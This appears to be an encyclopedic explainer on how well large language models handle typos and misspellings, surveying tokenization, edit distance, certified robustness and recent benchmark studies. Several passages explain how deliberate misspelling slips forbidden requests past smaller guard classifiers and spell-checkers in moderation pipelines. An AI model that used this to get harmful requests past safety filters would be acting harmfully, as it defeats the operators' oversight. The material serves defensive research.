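# Whether character-level typo robustness still matters for large language models

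## Typos, obfuscation and the systems that read text

Robustness to typos is a computer program's ability to give the same answer when a few characters of its input change but a human reader would still take the text to mean the same thing. Such programs include translation systems, spam filters, content moderation tools and large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn to predict and generate text from very large amounts of it. Researchers worked hard on the problem in the late 2010s, when a few wrong letters could ruin a translation or make a classifier (a program that sorts text into fixed categories, such as "spam" and "not spam") choose the wrong category. Large language models cope with misspelling far better than those systems. In *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a survey of the field, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) found a noticeable decline in papers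 on the subject that coincides with the arrival of these models. But deliberate misspelling still helps people get forbidden requests past the filters around these models. Whether the older research protects anything today depends a good deal on how machines take in text, so that comes first.

### Typos and obfuscation

A typo is an accidental character error, such as a wrong, missing, extra or swapped letter. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) traces the common kinds to slips of the hand, in which the typist hits a neighbouring key, swaps two adjacent letters, doubles a letter, presses a second key along with the intended one, or types a space that fails to register, so that two words run together. Obfuscation is the deliberate changing of characters so that the intended reader can still understand the text but a filter fails to detect it. For the sentence "The shop is closed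 on Monday", a hurried typist might produce "The shop is clsoed on Monday", while someone hiding the message from a crude keyword filter might write "The sh0p is cl0sed on M0nday".

Obfuscation is deliberate and typos are accidental, but a filter has only the characters to go on. People also misspell on purpose for harmless reasons, as when they stretch "wow" over a whole line for emphasis. Sperduti and Moreo note in their survey that sociolinguists count avoiding censorship and expressing group identity among the motives for unusual spelling. Obfuscation differs from other deliberate misspelling because it is meant to be understood by one reader and not by another.

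The number of edits is a weaker clue. Typos tend to be sparse and to fall on whatever word the typist was writing. Someone obfuscating text picks the words a filter reacts to and can keep changing letters until the text gets past it, which may take one letter or dozens. A study that adds random typos to a text therefore measures average damage, while one that searches for the most damaging edit measures the worst case. The two results can differ greatly for the same system and the same number of changed letters.

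### Counting edits

To say how far a changed text has moved from the original, researchers use edit distance, or Levenshtein distance: the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. The calculation for "closed" and "clsoed" goes like this. Both words begin with "c" and then "l", which drop out at no cost and leave "osed" against "soed". Substituting "s" for "o" and then "o" for "s" makes the two match, for a total of two edits. Deleting the "o" and putting it back after the "s" also costs two, and no single edit will do it. (A variant, the Damerau–Levenshtein distance, counts a swap of neighbouring letters as one edit, which fits typing better.)

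*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) counts inserted, deleted and substituted characters, while *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) splits the text at its spaces and counts the same edits in whole words. The two counts can differ, as four altered versions of the example sentence show.

| Altered version of "The shop is closed on Monday" | Distance in characters | Distance in words |
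|---|---|---|
| The shop is clsoed on Monday | 2 | 1 |
| The sh0p is cl0sed on M0nday | 3 | 3 |
| The shop is closedon Monday | 1 | 2 |
| The shop is open on Monday | 4 | 1 |

A missing space is one character edit but two word edits, because "on" disappears and "closed" changes into a different string. In the last row, a single word edit reverses the meaning, so a short edit distance doesn't guarantee that two texts have the same meaning.

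A small change in spelling can also turn one real word into another, as when "form" becomes "from". In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) studied how often this causes ambiguity when the inner letters of words are scrambled. The British National Corpus, a large collection of English, contains about 1.1 million distinct word forms, but they found only 1,372 that have the same first and last letters as another word and the same inner letters in a different order. They then blanked out such words in 2.55 million sentences and had BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, choose between the candidates. It preferred the right one 96.6% of the time. The rest of each sentence was spelt correctly, so the experiment measures how well BERT can identify a word from intact context, but not how well it copes when the context is scrambled too.

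### How a machine cuts up text

Most language models receive text as numbers rather than letters. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each with a number. The model looks up that number in a table to get a vector, a list of values that represents the token in all later computation. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains how the split affects what the model has to learn. If a tokenizer splits "dogs" into "dog" and "s", the model can reuse what it has learnt about "dog" but has to work out the plural, whereas a single token for "dogs" combines the word's meaning and the plural in one vector.

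The vocabulary, the list of available tokens, comes from data. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts from the smallest symbols, merges the pair that most often appears side by side in a body of text into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Frequent words end up as one token, while rarer ones stay in pieces even when spelled correctly. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the example of "Ostriches", which one tokenizer splits into "O", "str", "ich" and "es".

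A typo interferes with the merging. A common word like "closed" will probably have its own token, but "clsoed" lacks the letter sequence that leads to that token, so the tokenizer splits it into shorter pieces, perhaps "cl", "so" and "ed", which also occur in many unrelated words. This is called subword fragmentation. The model then receives several vectors, none of which stands for "closed", and must recover the word from their combination. Altıntaş and colleagues give a real example in Turkish, where a misplaced space in "gün sayısı" (day count) makes the tokenizer of Meta's Llama-3.2 produce "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı".

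Typos change which tokens the model receives but barely increase their number. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) misspelt one word in ten in a set of school mathematics problems by simulating neighbouring-key errors, and the average problem grew from 59 tokens to 62. Some typos are common enough to be in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so they are not split at all. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokenizer built on web pages full of "teh" is more likely to hold it as a single token than one built on carefully edited prose.

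Byte-level models do without a subword vocabulary and read text as the raw bytes in which computers store it, so a wrong letter changes only a byte or two and leaves the rest of the word alone. This makes their input longer. In *TokSuite*, the byte-level tokenizer ByT5 needs 4.40 tokens for an average English word, against 1.14 to 1.75 for the thirteen other tokenizers tested. To isolate the tokenizer's effect, Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen otherwise identical language models of about a billion parameters, one per tokenizer, and gave them easy questions containing typos, stray spaces and similar noise. The tokenizer did matter, as the models lost between 10% and 19% of their clean-question accuracy in English. The byte-level model lost 14%, only slightly less than the average of 15%, though it tied for the smallest loss in the other four languages.

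### The moderation pipeline

A message to a commercial chatbot usually passes through several programs, which together form a moderation pipeline. An input filter first scores how likely the text is to be harmful and blocks anything above a threshold the operator sets. The remaining text goes to the generating model, the large language model that writes the answer. This model can also refuse, because its developer has trained it to decline certain requests (safety training). If it answers, an output filter checks the draft before the user sees it. Services differ in which of these stages they run, and an ordinary email spam filter amounts to a pipeline with a single stage.

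Filters are usually much smaller than the model that generates the text, because they have to process every message and so delay and cost matter a lot. The filter is typically a guard classifier, a model trained only to flag harmful or manipulative text. It is often a relative of BERT with a few hundred million parameters or fewer. Some operators instead use an LLM judge, a general-purpose language model prompted to decide whether the text is allowed, or use both. An LLM judge is slower and more expensive than a guard classifier, but it reads text roughly as well as the model it guards.

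Obfuscation exploits the difference in size between the input filter and the generating model. It works when the filter fails to recognise a word that the generating model, with its own tokenizer and far more training text, still recognises. If the spelling is too mangled for either to recognise, the attacker gets past the filter but receives a useless answer. A generating model that reads misspelt text better therefore also gives attackers more disguises to try on a weaker filter. The operator can't simply block everything oddly spelt, because that would also block people who type badly, write in dialect or are still learning the language. When a harmless question contains an accidental typo, the concern is whether the answer gets worse, and that depends more on the generating model than on the filters.

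### Certificates and adaptive attackers

Attacking a classifier and counting its failures measures its robustness only to the attacks tried. A certificate is a proof that the classifier's answer on a particular input stays the same under every change within a stated limit. The certified radius is the largest number of edits that the proof covers for that input.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with an email that their classifier labels as spam with a certified radius of three words. An automated attack that inserts two words fools an unprotected model but can't fool the certified one, because the change is within that radius. The proof relies on random sampling, so it holds with a high probability chosen in advance, 95% in their experiments. The certificate would not cover a change of four words. It also guarantees only that the label is stable, not that it is correct, so if the classifier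 had wrongly called the email harmless, that label could have been certified too.

Certificates appeal to people because adaptive attackers, who know the defence and change their attack in response, tend to break other defences. A spell-checker in front of a filter will correct ordinary typos, but an adaptive attacker will look for misspellings that it changes into some other, innocent word. Huang and colleagues write that later attacks have routinely broken proposed defences, and they cite work showing that classifiers trained to withstand one kind of attack do less well against kinds they weren't trained on. A certificate backed by a valid proof can't be broken this way, though an adaptive attacker can still make more edits than it covers.

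### Where the concern came from

Until about 2010, typos gave researchers little reason to worry. Sperduti and Moreo's survey describes a 2007 experiment in which misspelling up to 40% of the words harmed topic classifiers less than expected, presumably because many telltale words survived. Typos became a greater concern with neural networks. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested translation systems on text with shuffled letters, keyboard slips and real human errors. They used BLEU, a score of overlap with a human translation, where higher is better. One leading German-to-English system fell from 34.22 to 0.61 when every word contained one keyboard typo, and to 10.68 when real errors replaced about 40% of the words. A German speaker translated a scrambled passage without trouble. Running Google's spell-checker first raised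 scores by a few points in French and German but slightly lowered them in Czech.

Those errors were numerous and either random or naturally occurring. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, used a single, carefully chosen error in each film review. Their program tried every permitted change to the inner letters of the review's words until a BERT classifier, trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones, changed its output. Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8%, which is worse than random guessing. Perhaps surprisingly, models that worked on characters or word pieces were more vulnerable than models that worked on whole words. A whole-word model treats nearly every misspelling as the same "unknown word", which leaves an attacker few options, whereas a finer-grained model receives a different input for each misspelling. The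 work was motivated by spammers, who had been misspelling words to get past filters for years.

Pruthi and colleagues partly repaired the damage by putting a word-recognition model in front of the classifier, which restored accuracy under attack to 75%. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that translation systems trained on artificially misspelt text recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the quality lost to natural errors. Those translation systems are now obsolete, so we can't infer from their results how a 2026 model behaves. The classifier results are still relevant because small models of the same family still serve as filters.

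People draw different conclusions from this record. Some regard typos as a solved problem because large models have seen so much misspelt text, and use context so well, that they no longer need special defences. Others hold that character-level weakness still does harm, because obfuscation gets requests past filters and ordinary typos still reduce accuracy, by 5 to 15 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in tests by Zhu and colleagues. A third group agrees that the weakness matters but doubts the remedy, because today's robustness certificates mostly cover a handful of edits to the input of a small classifier, and an attacker has little reason to stay within that limit.

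## The case that language models read through typos

The most optimistic view of typos is that language models became robust to them as a side effect of scale, so nobody needs to work on the problem any more. On this view, large language models recover the meaning of damaged text well enough that a few wrong letters rarely change what they do. They are also replacing small classifiers like the one that Pruthi and colleagues fooled with single misspellings in 2019, so a robustness certificate for such a classifier protects a kind of system that matters less every year.

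This view requires large models to handle the handful of edits that most current robustness certificates cover, and a good deal more, but not to be perfect. The models do this as released, without the add-ons and extra training that older systems needed. The argument depends on the models recovering the meaning, which researchers have tested with text far more damaged than any typist would produce.

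### Scrambled words in 2023

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023) provided an early test of how well models handle words with scrambled letters. The mildest version kept the first and last letters of each word in place, a harsher one kept only the first, and the harshest allowed every letter to move. Numerals stayed the same. The tasks included restoring the original sentence and answering questions about a scrambled passage. Many of the passages came from news quizzes from March to August 2023, which the models were unlikely to have memorised.

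With every word fully scrambled, the news sentences were on average about 135 character edits away from the originals. GPT-4 reduced that distance by 96%, to 5.5 edits. GPT-3.5-turbo, OpenAI's cheaper chat model at the time, reduced it by 78%. Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta, produced sentences that were further from the originals than the scrambled ones.

Cao and colleagues tested reading comprehension with 1,025 multiple-choice questions about short dialogues, scrambling the dialogue but leaving the question and answer choices readable. With every word scrambled, GPT-4 fell from 96.7% to 87.4% and GPT-3.5-turbo from 92.5% to 45.6%. Some of these correct answers are guesses that don't depend on the dialogue. When the researchers replaced the dialogue's letters with random ones, GPT-4 still scored 46.5% and GPT-3.5-turbo 26.1%. A fairer measure is the share of the gap between guessing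 and reading clean text that remains after scrambling. For GPT-4 that is (87.4 − 46.5) / (96.7 − 46.5), or about 82%, and for GPT-3.5-turbo it is about 29%. Milder scrambling did much less harm, and GPT-4 scored 96.4% when only the inner letters moved.

GPT-4's score on questions that required arithmetic fell much further, from 76.1% to 45.7%. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 46 questions, which would be a drop from 35 right answers to 21, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain. On a separate set of mathematical word problems, GPT-4's score barely fell, from 66.9% to 64.2%. The word problems came with worked examples that led the model to write out its steps, while the dialogue questions asked for the answer straight away. This difference may explain the gap, but Cao and colleagues didn't test it.

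Both OpenAI models are obsolete, and their scores are weak evidence of how a 2026 model would perform. The test also covered only scrambling, which is unusually gentle in one respect because it keeps every letter of the word, whereas hitting the wrong key replaces one letter with another.

### Typos, shuffling and invisible characters

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, compared three kinds of text damage on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They tested fourteen model settings: DeepSeek's V3.1 as a chat model and as a reasoning model (which writes out long working before it answers), two Llama models, and eight sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, two of them both with and without reasoning. They altered only words of three or more letters, so the numerals in the problems were unchanged.

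Their typos were severe. Each chosen word in turn lost an inner letter, had another letter replaced by a similar-looking or neighbouring one, had two adjacent letters swapped, and gained a random letter, so "world" might become "w0adl". They altered 30%, 50%, 70% or all of the eligible words this way. The shuffling put all the letters of a word in random order. The third method added one, two or three invisible control characters after every visible character. The text looks the same to a human reader, but it is broken into single letters with noise between them. The percentages below are the share of problems solved.

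| Model | Clean | Typos, 30% of words | Typos, all words | Shuffled, all words | One invisible character each | Three invisible characters each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 94.4 | 74.8 | 16.0 | 90.4 | 88.5 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 96.3 | 69.0 | 11.9 | 82.6 | 82.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 50.3 | 3.3 | 71.6 | 66.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 62.0 | 5.5 | 62.2 | 53.6 | 1.0 |
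| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 45.9 | 2.0 | 14.0 | 18.8 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.0 | 17.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 62.5 | 6.9 | 35.8 | 10.0 | 1.1 |

DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 90.4% on problems with the letters of every word shuffled, four points below its score on clean problems. Most people can't read such text at all. The result is good evidence against the view that tokenization is the weak point of language models, since shuffling destroys nearly every familiar token.

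Typos did far more harm. With 30% of the words damaged, the best model lost about 20 points, and with all of them damaged no model solved more than 16% of the problems. These figures overstate the harm from ordinary typing, where a misspelled word usually contains one error rather than four. When Zhuo and colleagues applied each error type alone, none lowered accuracy by more than 40%, even with every eligible word affected. Missing letters did the most damage and extra letters the least. But a loss of 40% from one error per word is still large for primary-school arithmetic, so the optimistic view depends on real typos being much sparser.

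The models differed most in how well they handled invisible characters. Adding one per visible character lowered the score of DeepSeek's reasoning model by 6 points and that of Llama-3.1-70B by 84. Performance also depended on how varied the noise was. Qwen3-30B solved 67.1% of the problems when the invisible character was always the same, and 2.2% when it varied as widely as the experiment allowed.

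### How much size explains

Larger models generally tolerate typos better, as expected if robustness comes with scale. Model size is usually measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. With 30% of words mistyped, the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters kept 29% of its clean score, and the one with 32 billion kept 65%. Under full shuffling, the smallest Qwen3 model scored under 1% and the largest scored 72%.

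Zhuo and colleagues conclude that larger models are consistently more robust, but their scores include exceptions. Under 30% typos, the 235-billion-parameter model did worse than the 32-billion and 14-billion ones. Part of the reason may be that it uses only 22 billion parameters for each token, though it still led the family on shuffled text. With one invisible character each, the 8-billion model beat the 14-billion one. Differences between families can also outweigh size. For example, Llama-3.1-70B was far behind Qwen3-32B on shuffled text and invisible characters, despite having more than twice the parameters.

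Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, found the same general pattern on a simpler task. They gave models a dictionary definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word, "cygnet". They kept only items that each model answered correctly on clean text, then inserted a stray letter or digit into between one and sixteen of the most important tokens. After one typo, Google's Gemma 2 still answered 86% correctly at 2 billion parameters, 93% at 9 billion and 95% at 27 billion, and the gap persisted with more typos. The researchers used the smallest model in each family to pick the important tokens, which may have aimed the typos where small models are weakest and so exaggerated the advantage of size. They also note that even the larger models lose accuracy and are still not robust enough. They cite *Tokenization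 Falling Short* (2024) for the earlier finding that larger models are more robust to typos.

Besides greater size, training on damaged text can help a model read it. Cao and colleagues took Llama-2-13b, which could not restore fully scrambled sentences, and trained it further on Wikipedia text in which some of the words were scrambled. It then restored such sentences better than Falcon-180b, a model with almost fourteen times as many parameters. Further training on text with swapped neighbouring letters, which resembles ordinary typing errors, also helped when the first letter of each word stayed in place. The largest models learn from enormous amounts of web writing, which contains plenty of errors, and nobody outside the companies can separate the effect of size from that of data. This uncertainty doesn't much weaken the optimistic argument, which needs only that robustness arrives without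 special effort. But it does mean that a developer who filters training text heavily, or trains a small model on clean prose, can't count on that robustness.

### How models recover a damaged word

Sperduti and Moreo found that scrambling the letters of English words rarely makes them ambiguous, even when the first and last letters move too. With letter order ignored, "listen" and "silent" become the same string, but only about 13,900 distinct words, or 1.27% of the vocabulary in their corpus, collide with another word in this way. Using clean surrounding text, BERT still chose the right candidate 97% of the time across 36 million sentences. The letters and nearby words contain most of the information needed to read scrambled English, and because BERT is tiny by current standards, this result suggests that a model doesn't need enormous scale to use that information, at least when the rest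 of the sentence is intact.

Subword fragmentation reduces large models' accuracy only slightly. Zhuo and colleagues fed Qwen3-30B correctly spelt problems with every character as a separate token, and it solved 91.4% of them, against 94.1% with normal tokens. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 93.6% to 88.3%. Splitting words at random points lowered both models' scores by less than one percentage point. Large models can evidently reassemble a word from pieces they rarely see together, provided that all of the letters are there. The smallest Qwen3 fell from 58.9% to 24.0%, so this ability improves with model size.

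Typos are harder than shuffled letters because they destroy information. Shuffled "world" still has all five of its letters, while "w0adl" has lost two and gained two false ones. In *Tokenization Falling Short*, too, random additions, deletions and replacements hurt models more than reordered letters did. Once letters are missing, the model has to rely on the surrounding words. When Zhuo and colleagues put a few sentences of irrelevant story before each problem and damaged the longer text in the same way, Qwen3-30B's accuracy with 30% typos rose from 48.2% to about 60%. The extra text seems to have helped the model work out the damaged words. But when all words were shuffled, adding the story lowered accuracy from 40.7% to about 1%, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own summary that the model is robust to longer shuffled text.

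Some of the recovery is visible in the model's answers. Zhuo and colleagues had Qwen3-30B sort its own answers by whether it had written out a clean version of the problem before solving it. With 30% typos, it had done so in nearly every answer. About two thirds of the answers contained a faithful version, and 70% of those reached the right result. Another 30% contained a version with mistakes, and only 4% of those reached the right result. The sorting is rough. The model probably labeled some faulty versions as faithful, because 30% of the answers in the faithful group were wrong, compared with about 6% of its answers on clean text.

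Asking the model to write a clean copy of the text first helped when the noise could be stripped away. With single invisible characters, the instruction raised accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and a single worked example raised it to 78.8%. With typos in 30% of words, the instruction barely changed accuracy (48.2% to 48.7%), presumably because a model that can't identify a word can't write it correctly either.

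The rest of the recovery happens inside the model, before it writes anything. When Qwen3-30B writes out a cleaned version of a problem, it produces "the" as one token rather than letter by letter, which led Zhuo and colleagues to conclude that it has already identified the word. They also looked at the attention heads of a smaller Qwen3 model, the components that determine which earlier tokens influence the current one, and found some that concentrate on the visible characters and largely ignore the invisible ones. The model's internal representation of the noisy text still drifts further from that of the clean text as the passage gets longer, so the model isn't applying a fixed rule that deletes noise. For shuffled words, they suggest that the model's position encoding, which gives neighbouring letters similar codes, might let it treat those letters as a group, but no experiment supports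 this conjecture.

Tsuji and colleagues searched for the neurons responsible, meaning individual values computed in the model's layers that were more active on mistyped text than on clean text. Because a typo also splits a word into more tokens, they added a control in which the word was spelt correctly but split into the same number of tokens. They counted a neuron only if the typo activated it more than both the clean and the split versions did, then set the output of the top 0.5% to zero.

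With the neurons that responded to typos switched off, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters fell from 86% to 73% on mistyped definitions, while switching off random neurons made no real difference. But it also fell from 100% to 84% on clean definitions. The 27-billion version lost about four points on each. So these neurons don't form a separate spelling corrector that a developer could isolate and strengthen. They seem to process word forms and grammar in general, which typos make harder. They were mostly near the beginning in Gemma 2 and near the end in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with many in the middle layers of all three. Tsuji and colleagues think the middle ones use the wider context. The attention heads that responded to typos likewise spread their attention broadly over the text instead of focusing on particular tokens.

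All this is consistent with robustness being a side effect, since models seem to read damaged words with the same mechanisms they use to read words in general. For the same reason, nobody can certify this robustness, because there is no component whose correctness one could check, and recovery gets worse gradually as damage increases.

### Where the argument holds

The evidence suggests that large models recover the meaning of damaged text in many tasks. A strong model can answer questions about a passage in which every word is scrambled, and one or two typos in a prompt usually don't change its answer.

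This evidence doesn't show that models recover reliably. The arithmetic questions in the 2023 study are one reason for doubt, and current models' losses on multi-step reasoning are another. Most of the evidence is also in English. Typos work differently in Korean, where the computer assembles typed letters into syllable blocks and one wrong key can break up a block. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that existing tests mostly ignore such errors and describes models as vulnerable to them. The location of an error matters too. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, small edits to the instruction that defines a task, not to the text the model works on, substantially lowered the results of Llama 3 and Flan-T5, an older Google model.

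None of these studies looked at which systems companies run, so they don't support the claim that small classifiers are disappearing, and small filters are still cheaper. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that models which understand damaged text could help to catch disguised harmful text, but only alongside other defences, since understanding fails once the damage is heavy enough. Small detectors may also fail on text that the large model reads without trouble. *Latent Undertow* (2026), subtitled "How Ordinary Typos Break Probes", studies detectors that read a language model's internal values, and starts from the premise that the model itself answers a mistyped prompt much as it answers a clean one. If that is usually true, a large model's skill at reading typos does not help the filter in front of it.

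## The case that misspellings still cost accuracy

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that a few ordinary-looking typos lower the scores of large models, even though a strong model can answer questions about text that most people can't read. If the studies are right, people get worse answers every day because of their own typos, with no attacker involved. The fullest evidence comes from a study by Zhu and colleagues, accepted for EMNLP 2026, a large conference on language processing. They measured the drop in scores and then tried to trace it inside the models.

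### Keyboard slips, swapped letters and filler words

Zhu and colleagues altered text in three ways. Keyboard errors replaced one letter of a word with its neighbour on the keyboard, turning "explains" into "expkains". Letter swaps exchanged two adjacent letters. The third change added "um" or "you know" where a speaker might pause, without misspelling any words. They altered 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the words in four sets of questions: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (choosing the sensible way to do a practical task), HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems, which Zhuo and colleagues also used).

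The researchers tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each set, and repeated the test with three random draws. With one word in ten altered, the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on the mathematics problems fell from 84.5% to 70.6% under keyboard errors and to 56.9% under letter swaps. Filler words changed no model's accuracy by as much as two percentage points on any set.

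The researchers also ran GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, on 100 questions from each set, with one word in ten misspelt. They tested it with extended reasoning off and with reasoning set to high. They did not test it with filler words. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Question set | No reasoning: clean | Keyboard errors | Letter swaps | High reasoning: clean | Keyboard errors | Letter swaps |
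|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 88 | 77 | 87 | 89 | 70 | 86 |
| PIQA | 95 | 79 | 88 | 91 | 83 | 90 |
| HellaSwag | 83 | 77 | 86 | 86 | 63 | 78 |
| GSM8K | 97 | 93 | 82 | 96 | 87 | 73 |
| Average | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |

Keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by about 9 points on average without extended reasoning and by about 15 with it. A 9-point drop over 400 questions is too large to be luck. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the problem worse, perhaps because the model carries an early misreading through more steps. That conclusion is shakier, since the two settings differ by about 23 correct answers out of 400 on the misspelt questions. Individual results are also noisy. For example, GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored three points higher on HellaSwag after letter swaps. In tests by Zhuo and colleagues, typos lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek's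 model less with reasoning than without.

### From broken words to wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues propose that misspellings reduce accuracy by breaking words into more subword tokens. Each attention head divides a fixed amount of weight among the tokens, so weight on the fragments leaves less for the rest of the text, an effect they call attention diversion. In one set of runs, the misspelt positions received about 12% of the attention, compared with 8% when the same words were spelt correctly. In an extreme case, a mathematics problem grew from 48 tokens to 63. The fragments received 67% of the attention in some middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and the model answered 4, a number it had copied from the problem, instead of 14.

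Taking attention away from the fragments lowered scores on the mathematics problems by up to 31 points, which suggests that diverted attention isn't the whole problem. The model evidently needs the fragments to work out the intended word.

A finer-grained experiment copied parts of a model's run on clean text into its run on the misspelt text. With only the clean attention pattern, the model attends to the right places, but the vectors there still come from broken word pieces. With only the clean word vectors, the content is right, but the model still weights it badly. Swapping letters in 100 mathematics problems had lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 34 points. Clean attention alone lowered it by another 14, while clean vectors alone recovered 19 points and the two together recovered 24. Clean attention alone hurt all four models, three of them clearly, and clean vectors alone clearly helped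 only Llama. Both together recovered between 45% and 71% of the loss in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but nothing reliable in Qwen.

Restoring both is almost the same as giving the model the clean text, so the recovery is unsurprising. The failure of the single repairs is more informative because it suggests that a developer can't correct for misspellings by adjusting attention. The uncertainty is wide, though, and the 71% for Llama could be as low as 41%.

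### How well the controls hold up

Misspelling also lengthens the prompt slightly, so the researchers had to rule out length as the cause of lower accuracy. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 500 mathematics problems and padded one version with neutral words to match the length of the misspelt ones. The model solved 69.4% of the clean problems, 68.6% with filler, 66.2% with padding, 64.2% with keyboard errors and 68.2% with letter swaps. Accuracy was two points (ten problems) lower with keyboard errors than with padding, but two points higher with letter swaps than with padding. This is thin evidence that fragmentation, rather than length, lowers accuracy.

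Zhu and colleagues concede that the letter swaps don't fit and rely instead on a statistical analysis of 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the clean question correctly. A rise of one standard deviation in fragmentation was associated with 1.9 times the odds of failure, or 2.8 times after they adjusted for added length. But those cases mix light and heavy misspelling, and more misspelt words produce more fragments, so the analysis can't show whether the fragments or the missing letters caused the failures.

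The measured loss also varies widely between experiments. With one word in ten altered, letter swaps lowered Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score by 28 points in the main results and about one point in the length experiment. Keyboard errors lowered it by 18 points in the main results, 5 in the length experiment and 38 in a test on 100 problems. The researchers mention that some of their experiments used different questions, prompts or code for inserting errors, and these choices seem to affect the results a great deal.

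Like the letter-by-letter test by Zhuo and colleagues, a control experiment with Llama-3.3-70B suggests that broken tokens are not enough to cause failure. Zhu and colleagues gave the model math problems with errors imitating those of scanning software, which confuses letters of similar shape. These errors broke up words more than any other change they tried, yet the model still solved 91% to 93% of the problems, compared with 95% on clean text. Letter swaps broke up words less but lowered accuracy to 79%. They infer that broken tokens do harm only when the resulting pieces are unfamiliar.

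### Repairs that did not work

In 2019, Pruthi and colleagues recovered much of a classifier's lost accuracy by correcting its input first. Zhu and colleagues tried correcting prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, with 100 questions per condition. A spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to keyboard errors on BoolQ and 13% on the mathematics questions, but after letter swaps it lowered accuracy further on both because it substituted real but incorrect words. Warning the model that the text might contain errors lowered accuracy every time.

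Asking the model to rewrite the prompt before answering recovered half the accuracy lost to keyboard errors on mathematics, but it lowered accuracy on BoolQ from 73% to 13% because the model also rewrote the passage that the question was about. Rewriting by the much larger Llama-3.3-70B restored accuracy on BoolQ after keyboard errors and made no difference in the other three conditions.

They then built a detector that looks for rare words, surprising tokens and unusual splits. It found misspelt words fairly well without seeing the clean text. However, the corrector paired with it restored the original word only 67% to 70% of the time, and using the two together did not improve accuracy in any of eight tests. A confident miscorrection removes the sign that something is wrong, which the misspelling at least gave the model.

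### Altered numbers and answer options

Zhu and colleagues describe their changes as preserving the meaning of the text, which is true for most words, but they also altered digits. If swapping digits turns 48 apples into 84, a model that reads the new problem perfectly will be marked wrong.

In 237 cases, one of the four smaller models had solved the clean problem and was then given a version with swapped letters. The answer became wrong 77% of the time when the swaps damaged a number, and 33% of the time when they didn't. Damage to a number was the only significant predictor of failure. The share of damaged tokens and the amount of diverted attention added nothing, which makes it harder to explain the failures by attention diversion.

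The larger models' scores fit the same explanation. On BoolQ, PIQA and HellaSwag, keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's scores more than letter swaps did in both settings, and the same was true of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. This makes sense because a swap keeps every letter of the word. On the mathematics, letter swaps did more harm in all three cases. Llama-3.3-70B lost 13 points on the mathematics to letter swaps and one to keyboard errors. The most likely reason swaps did more harm only in mathematics is that they changed the numbers.

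If a problem contains two numbers of two or more digits, and the researchers alter one word in ten at random, the chance of altering at least one of those numbers is roughly 1 − 0.9², or 19%. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning lost 15 points on the mathematics problems to swaps. Altered numbers alone could account for most of that loss, and the errors they cause shouldn't count as failures to read typos. But they can't explain all of the small models' errors, since those models failed on a third of the problems whose numbers were intact.

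The largest losses from keyboard errors came in PIQA and HellaSwag, where questions rarely depend on numbers. These losses are harder to interpret because Zhu and colleagues don't say whether they also misspelt the answer options. Two options often differ by a single word, and a typo in that word can make them indistinguishable. With 30% of words altered by keyboard errors, Qwen3.5-9B scored 49% on PIQA, about what guessing between two options would give. The Korean and Japanese studies below left the options unchanged and found smaller losses.

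### What happens in other languages

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried harder to imitate real typing. Their program replaces a letter with a neighbour on the keyboard used for that language, adds or drops letters, and swaps two letters only if different hands type them. It alters long words more often than short ones and never changes numbers, whether written as digits or words. When people judged 15 English sentences corrupted this way, they found 10 natural on average, compared with fewer than 5 when typos were inserted without regard to the keyboard.

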